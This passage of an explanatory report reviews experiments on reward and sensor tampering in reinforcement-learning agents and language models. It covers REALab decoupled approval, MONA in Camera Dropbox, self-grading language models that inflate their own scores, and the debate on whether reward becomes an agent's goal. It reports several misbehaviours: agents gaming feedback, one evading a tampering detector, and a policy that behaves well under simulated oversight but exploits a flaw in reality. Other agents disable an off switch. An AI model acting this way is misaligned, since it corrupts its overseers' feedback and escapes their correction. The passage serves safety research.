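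An approver that learns from limited data may be much less useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reused one of the MONA gridworlds, in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Heath replaced the exact approval with scores from two trained classifiers, one estimating the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. In the best run with a learned approver, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent under exact approval.

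That run had only 1,536 training steps, while the original MONA experiments used about a million. Heath interprets the result as a sign of insufficient optimisation, and longer training might have improved it or uncovered a hack. The classifiers also needed training data in which someone had already distinguished hacked from intended behaviour, so the designers had to know what they were trying to prevent, as they did on Seek-Avoid.

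### Generalisation and later use

Uesato and colleagues evaluated their agents only on the tasks used in training. They raise, but do not test, the question of whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper after training in an environment where safeguards made tampering impossible. For instance, an agent might train in a room with its register blocks behind glass and later work in a room without the glass. Its training would contain no examples of what happens when it moves the blocks, so its behaviour would depend on how its network generalised from other objects. To study this question, they propose starting with a theoretical analysis of simple linear models.

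Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test" (in programming, a unit test is a small check on one part of a program). An agent design that fails there has a real weakness, but one that passes could still fail against kinds of tampering that the blocks cannot represent.

No other group appears to have replicated the REALab experiments or used the platform. Limited access may be part of the reason, since Kumar and colleagues introduced it as their "internal platform". Decoupled approval has had more influence than REALab itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), for example, compares it with current-reward-function optimisation and other designs that limit what an agent has an incentive to influence. The *MONA* experiments on short-sighted agents used three environments of their own rather than REALab.

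## Short-sighted optimisation without decoupling

Besides using separate queries, the decoupled agents in REALab differed from Standard RL by having a discount factor of 0 and learning from approval instead of reward. These other differences may explain some of the fall in tampering. Uesato and colleagues checked this with approval agents that were short-sighted but not decoupled. Farquhar and colleagues later relied on short-sighted approval alone.

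### What a discount factor of 0 changes

Suppose a house robot gets an approval score from its supervisor after each action, and an episode lasts two steps. The robot starts in the hall, where it can tidy for a score of 1 or climb to the attic for a score of 0. At the second step it can tidy wherever it is, again for a score of 1. The attic also has a switch that adds 10 to the supervisor's score. The true score for flipping it is 0, so the robot observes 10.

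| Plan | Observed at step 1 | Observed at step 2 | Value at the start, γ = 0.9 | Value at the start, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, then tidy | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Climb, then tidy | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Climb, then flip the switch | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The robot with a discount factor of 0.9 climbs to the attic because it values the switch at 9. The myopic robot compares only the immediate scores, 1 for tidying and 0 for climbing, so it stays in the hall and tidies. A moderately low discount factor would not keep the robot in the hall, because it climbs whenever 10γ is greater than 1 + γ, that is, whenever γ is above 1/9.

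If the myopic robot starts in the attic instead, it flips the switch, because that scores 10 and tidying scores 1. The robot's job can also take it to the attic. Suppose a window there is broken and the supervisor gives climbing a score of 2. The robot climbs up because of the window, and the switch is then within reach.

A decoupled robot in the attic would not flip the switch, because flipping it raises the average answers about both actions equally, as in Example D9. Myopia removes the robot's reason to seek out a chance to tamper, but decoupling is needed to remove its reason to take a chance that is already there.

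### Approval agents in REALab

Uesato and colleagues trained approval agents without decoupling on Unlock Door. The Q-learning agents tampered in 26 per cent of episodes and had a mean true return of 9.5, while the policy-gradient agents tampered in 18 per cent and had a mean true return of 13.4.

These agents tampered when a register was in their path and otherwise left the blocks alone. In one recorded episode, the agent gathers apples until it comes across a register, throws it, and then goes back to gathering apples. It may do so because throwing a base block shifts all later scores by about the same amount, so the real differences in approval determine its actions again.

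Standard RL, which is also a form of Q-learning, tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. With myopic approval, the rate for Q-learning was 52 percentage points lower, at 26 per cent, and adding decoupling reduced it to 12 per cent. For policy gradients, decoupling reduced the rate from 18 per cent to 6 per cent. The oracle also tampered in 6 per cent of episodes, so decoupling removed all of the remaining excess over the oracle for policy gradients and 14 of the 20 percentage points for Q-learning.

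Decoupling had less effect on how well the agents did the task. It raised the return by 2.4 for Q-learning but by only 0.3 for policy gradients, which is within the variation between seeds.

The drop of 52 points does not isolate the effect of myopia, because standard RL also learned from rewards instead of approval and trained for three times as long. Uesato and colleagues did not train a long-sighted agent on approval, so the effect of the shorter horizon cannot be separated from that of the different feedback. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, because the agents in each pair differed only in how they chose their queries and, for Q-learning, in the correction that decoupling requires.

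These figures also depend on the room's layout. Kumar and colleagues placed the register blocks where agents would discover tampering, and approval agents would presumably have tampered less if the blocks had been in a far corner. Uesato and colleagues suggest that myopia may be enough if every opportunity to tamper is far from the routes a good policy takes. On Seek-Avoid, tampering was rare with or without decoupling. Decoupling raised the return there from 10.0 to 13.4 for Q-learning but lowered it slightly for policy gradients, from 14.4 to 13.7.

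Example D9 is the opposite extreme because agents can tamper at every step. Myopia alone did not protect the ordinary approval learners there.

### A camera that the agent can block

Farquhar and colleagues call their method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They tested it on sensor tampering in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and should push one of two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the episode doesn't end when the other goes in, so the agent can push both into the hole.

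The observed reward is 1 for each box. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Both include a penalty of 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. The honest plan earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 under either reward. The hack has an observed return of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and a true return of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

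The agent gets no immediate reward for blocking the camera. The benefit comes several steps later, when the second box goes in, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to block the camera.

Such an agent would not normally head for the hole either, so it needs approval. Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best policy for the intended reward, then used the value of each state under that policy as the approval. A state is worth 1 − 0.01n if the ideal policy needs n more steps to finish. From a state eight steps away, a move in the right direction leads to a value of 0.93, while a wasted move that takes another step to undo leads to 0.91. The agent can reach the hole by always choosing the move that leads to the highest value.

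### Varying how far ahead the agent looks

Most of the policies in this gridworld were computed, not learned. Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeats the update

V(s) ← max E[r(s, a) + V(s′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a, and r includes the approval. After M updates, the agent takes the best action for a horizon of M steps. M = 1 gives MONA, and M = 50 covers the whole episode, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

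With perfect approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. Farquhar and colleagues gave short-sighted and long-sighted agents the same supervision, so this comparison isolates the effect of the horizon, which the REALab comparison with Standard RL could not do.

They then added random noise to the approval. The noisier it was, the further ahead the agent had to look to do the task well. The small gap between 0.93 and 0.91 helps to explain this, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, as used in one test, would hide it almost completely. An agent with a longer horizon can also see the reward of 1 for a box. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the hack.

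Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided the hack better than it did with very noisy approval. This fits the idea that the short horizon protects against the hack while approval helps the agent do the task.

The safe range of horizons depends on how long the hack takes. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the further ahead it could look without hacking. Designers of a real system would not know the length of the shortest hack, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious estimate.

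They could not prove that a shorter horizon is always safer. An agent might block a sensor by accident because the move scores well in the short term, and then need only a few more steps to benefit from the blocked sensor. A longer horizon also does not always bring a higher return. In a three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

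### Learned policies in the same gridworld

A discount factor of 0 does not guarantee that a learner behaves myopically. In the game of cooperating and defecting described earlier, Q-learning with this discount factor often kept cooperating for the sake of later rewards. This is a good reason to test learned policies too, as Farquhar and colleagues did. They trained neural networks with PPO, splitting each recorded episode into single steps and adding the approval to each step's reward. Over ten trials, MONA converged to pushing one box into the hole, while ordinary PPO converged to blocking the camera.

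Heath gives the final rates from the published data. Ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. MONA never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

MONA might have done well only because its agents never discovered the hack. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. They ran only three trials, all with similar results. This is better evidence about incentives than a low hacking rate alone, because the agent already had plenty of experience with the hack and its rewards.

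However, the learned policies were trained with a very good approver, derived from the intended reward, which the designers had written down and the agent never saw. The approver had to account for the fact that only the first box counts, but it did not need a rule against blocking the camera.

### The price of a short horizon

A MONA agent almost always collects less observed reward than a fully optimised long-sighted agent. In Camera Dropbox this is the aim, since the extra reward comes from the second box. In other tasks, the lost reward may come from good plans that the approver did not foresee.

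Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future value of each action under the best possible policy, the one-step agent also finds a best policy. If the approval is based on an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose a better action than the expert would have taken. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but it still relies on the expert's foresight.

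Farquhar and colleagues' example of what this could rule out is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Leading players thought the move was a mistake until they saw how the game developed. An approver with their judgement would have given it a low score, and a myopic agent would probably not have learned it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

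The approver could avoid this problem by waiting to see each action's results, but that would bring back the hack. In the attic example, an approver that scored climbing by the total that followed would give it 10, and the myopic robot would climb. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its observed results.

### Tampering in a single step

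The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a fixed table that the agent could not alter, so the experiment did not test corrupt approval. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to control the approval for its present action, for instance by misleading the person who gives it. Decoupled approval addresses this incentive, although its proofs assume that the corruption does not depend on the query.

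Designers have some control over how much an agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. People may find larger actions easier to score, but Uesato and colleagues point out that each one could start a long series of movements that ends in tampering. Myopia therefore offers less protection when a single action covers more, which strengthens the case for decoupling.

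A language model that grades its own work can tamper in one step by giving itself a high grade. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting tested this on film reviews and single-digit arithmetic as well as the summaries described earlier, and included a second small model, Mistral-7B. They measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the link to reward accounts for the difference of roughly 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, perhaps because the correct answer is clearer. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and tamper at the same time.

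Africa and Ting call this separation of grade and reward "decoupling", but it is a stronger remedy than decoupled approval, where the agent has to learn from scores that its own actions may have corrupted. The external score came from reference answers that the model could not influence, much as the oracle in REALab received the true reward directly.

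## What a low tampering rate says about what an agent pursues

On Unlock Door, the DA-PG agent disturbed the register blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, no more often than the oracle. This figure describes what the agent did in one room after one course of training. An agent might have such a low rate for several reasons, and each gives different grounds for expecting it to behave well elsewhere.

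### Three explanations for a low rate

The agent may never have discovered that it can tamper. Most learning algorithms reinforce only actions the agent has tried, so it won't learn a hack it never tries, however much reward the hack would bring. The REALab agents were in this position until Kumar and colleagues moved the registers. Training can even make a rare action rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports this for language models that had to learn when to abandon a familiar action. If their training text rarely showed such switching, reinforcement learning did not teach it and made it rarer.

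Alternatively, the agent may have tampered during training, but training did not reinforce the tampering. Such an agent is indifferent to the blocks, so it doesn't seek them out but knocks them aside if they are in its way.

Another possibility is that the agent has learned to rate tampering itself as bad. If so, it should avoid the blocks even when it loses something by doing so.

| Reason for the low rate | If tampering becomes easier to discover | If the shortest route runs through the blocks |
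|---|---|---|
| The agent never discovered tampering | It tampers more | It hits the blocks and may learn to do so deliberately |
| Training did not reinforce tampering | Its rate changes only through accidental contact | It hits the blocks |
| The agent rates tampering as bad | Its rate stays low | It takes a longer way round |

If the supervisor takes no account of tampering, the best that training can produce is indifference. Example D9 doesn't show this, because its corrupting action also has the lower true approval, 0 rather than 1. Suppose the supervisor gave both actions an approval of 1. If the agent takes the corrupting action with probability p, the average answer is 1 + 10p whichever action it asks about. The difference between a DA-QL agent's estimates for the two actions would shrink to zero, and it would have no reason to prefer either. Decoupling removes the corruption from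 the comparison, so only the supervisor's approval can teach the agent to prefer one action.

Designers who want an agent to avoid tampering have to make the feedback account for it. Uesato and colleagues did this by training a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 0.5. For the oracle, the penalty lowered the tampering rate from 6 to 2 per cent. The return fell only from 14.8 to 14.4, which is within the variation between seeds. The drop in tampering is the best sign of active avoidance on Unlock Door, but the oracle had nothing to gain from tampering even without the penalty.

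The detector missed no tampering episodes when Uesato and colleagues tested it on a separate Standard RL agent. But an agent that received its reward from a register and trained against the detector learned to evade it. It spun between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. The penalty discouraged only the kind of tampering that the detector recognised.

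### Whether reward becomes the goal

A high tampering rate may not mean that an agent wants reward. Alex Turner argues against this kind of inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and he does not expect training to produce such agents in general.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever an AI agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the agent to do so, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. The agent may later work out what the button does. However, training has never strengthened a plan to press it, so this knowledge alone gives the agent no reason to press it. Turner even expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to leave the button alone, because pressing it could change the agent so that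 it no longer puts rubbish away.

The agent would then avoid tampering without any penalty from the evaluator, much as a TI-considering agent protects its reward function. To do this, the agent must be able to predict how training will change it. The small trained agents in these experiments could not, except for MCVL, whose designers programmed the prediction in.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy for its reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to explore everything, and that a real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In 2023 he added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO.

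He also considers an agent that happens to hit the button early in training, which would make the agent more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away until the agent can predict the effects of pressing it. This exception covers most of the experiments in small worlds, because researchers deliberately make tampering easy to discover.

Paul Christiano, replying to Turner, argued that gradient descent favours policies that collect more reward. He said that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to collect more reward than trying to complete the task. Turner had already answered a version of this argument in the essay, saying that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward.

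Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this equality is fragile. If getting high scores from a human rater is slightly easier than doing what the rater wants, an agent that predicts the scores can almost always earn a little more reward than one that simply does the task. Steve Byrnes replied that a small advantage need not determine which policy training produces, since other features of training, such as regularisation, may favour the policy with slightly less reward.

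Other critics object that the argument covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. The objection is clearly right about a planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because its program explicitly compares actions by predicted reward. For model-free learners, whether the objection holds depends largely on how closely reward and task coincide in training and on whether the agent tries actions for which they differ.

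### The learner on the corrupt tile

The Q-learning agent on the 2017 grid spent about 90% of its steps on the corrupt tile. An experimenter could test whether it was pursuing the reward or the tile by moving the false reading to a different tile after training.

If the experimenter also stopped the agent from learning, it would still go to the old tile and stay there, even though that tile now gave a reading of only 0.1, because the highest entries in its table would lead there. By this test the policy pursues the tile, and the agent is not a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

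If the agent could keep learning, the low readings would gradually reduce the table's entries for the old tile. Random moves would eventually take the agent to the new tile, and its policy would change. The learning algorithm therefore tracks the observed reward, while the policy at any moment depends only on the table. The dispute arises partly because people use "the agent" for both the algorithm and the policy.

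"Neither" is probably the best answer for the trained policy. The entries in its table estimate future reward, which supports Turner's critics, but nothing in the table represents reward separately from the places where the agent used to receive it. By contrast, if someone changed the reward function's parameters on the rocks-and-diamonds board, a current-reward-function planner would change its plan at the next step without any training, because it consults the function directly.

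Everitt and colleagues never moved the corrupt tile, so their experiment cannot confirm these predictions. But the predictions follow from the Q-learning update and would be easy to check.

### Objectives and learning algorithms

The gap between the algorithm and the policy also limits what a theoretical analysis can show. One approach is to assume that the agent maximises a known function and work out which behaviour would score highest. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna do this in the last version of the reward-tampering paper, defining an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that increases its observed reward. They state that they consider only whether the training process has the right objective, not whether a learned model might pursue a different one.

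Uesato and colleagues start instead from the learning algorithm and work out where its updates push the policy. They ask how to tell from a program's code which function it optimises, if any. The two versions of DA-QL show why this is hard, since they received the same kind of feedback but tended to learn opposite preferences. Neural-network systems complicate the question further because they may train on some experiences more often than others, learn auxiliary tasks at the same time, or combine several optimisers that work at different speeds.

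Uesato and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. Analyzing objectives can suggest a good design, and analyzing the algorithm can check the assumptions behind it. They add that examining the trained models themselves may also be desirable, but they call its feasibility an open problem.

### When a supervisor changes the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested how much the choice of algorithm matters. They extended the MDP with a function

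P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. This allows a supervisor to override the agent, perhaps after checking what its policy would do in other states. The agents could not tamper with their reward, but they could learn to get around the supervision.

Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, two versions of SARSA, and an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES. SARSA's update depends on the agent's next action, so the update is ambiguous when a supervisor can replace that action. Empirical SARSA uses the action that took place, while virtual SARSA draws one from the agent's own policy. UH-CMA-ES tries out whole policies and repeatedly adjusts them towards those with the highest total reward.

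All four algorithms are meant to learn the same policies in an ordinary MDP. When a supervisor modifies actions, Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the policy that would be best without modification, as long as every action still occurs in every state.

In the Simulation-Oversight environment, the agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. Before an agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, and it receives a reward of −3.

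Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The expected returns in the table follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | Action in simulation | Intended action in reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
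| UH-CMA-ES | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. The Q-learning agent does far worse because, when the supervisor forces it to abort, it records the −3 under "abort", the action that took place. Occasionally a random action in the simulation satisfies the supervisor, and the real exploit goes through and earns 3. The agent therefore values choosing reality at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, although that choice actually earns −2.6, and more training would not correct the error.

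Empirical SARSA takes the forced aborts into account when it estimates the value of reality, so it avoids the place where the supervisor can intervene. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. A tester who looked only at the simulation would therefore record no exploitation. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until the stakes are higher. The policy consists of nine adjustable numbers, so this pattern doesn't require any understanding of deception.

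Langlois and Everitt also used two gridworlds from DeepMind's collection. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In a smaller version of Whisky-Gold, the agent gets a small reward for drinking whisky, but random actions then replace 90 per cent of its choices.

Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The whisky result shows that Q-learning and virtual SARSA ignore any change to their actions, including a harmful one, so their leaving the switch alone is not evidence that they respect the supervisor. These results are a little weaker than those from Simulation-Oversight, because some individual runs of virtual SARSA fluctuated between strategies on Off-Switch, and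 the paper gives the number of runs as 15 in one place and 10 in another.

According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning would avoid the whisky if its program recorded the action the agent chose instead of the one that took place. The world and the rewards would stay the same.

Another test included REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm of the kind Turner's essay addresses. The agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. Choosing at random would earn 0 on average. REINFORCE earned −0.54, Q-learning and both versions of SARSA earned −0.46, and the evolution strategy earned 0.55. These results support Turner's claim that reinforcement learning need not produce a policy that maximises reward, but not his account of what such policies pursue instead, because the failures came from wrong assumptions about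 which actions would take place.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

If experimenters start from a policy that already tampers, they can rule out that a low tampering rate only means the agent never discovered how to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues did this in three MONA trials, and the agents unlearned the hack. MCVL provides similar evidence because its program can reject a hack only after the agent has tried it.

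The evidence from REALab is less direct. Ordinary approval agents discovered tampering in the same room, and the decoupled agents still disturbed the blocks in some episodes after training. The decoupled agents therefore very probably disturbed them during training too, but the published rates do not show how often.

An experimenter could distinguish indifference from avoidance by putting the blocks on the shortest route and varying the length of the detour. An indifferent agent would go through the blocks however short the detour was, while an agent that rated tampering as bad would take the detour unless it expected to lose more from the extra distance than from touching the blocks. Uesato and colleagues did not run this test, but DA-PG's match with the oracle is what we would expect from an indifferent agent.

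MCVL came closest to showing costly avoidance in Absent Supervisor, where the agent kept to the longer path even when unsupervised. But the shortcut it avoided did not alter the reward process.

Even an agent that took a long detour around the blocks might have learned only to avoid objects that look like them. A stricter test would be to send the feedback through an unfamiliar object and check whether the agent leaves that alone too. Neither the REALab experiments nor the MCVL experiments included this test.
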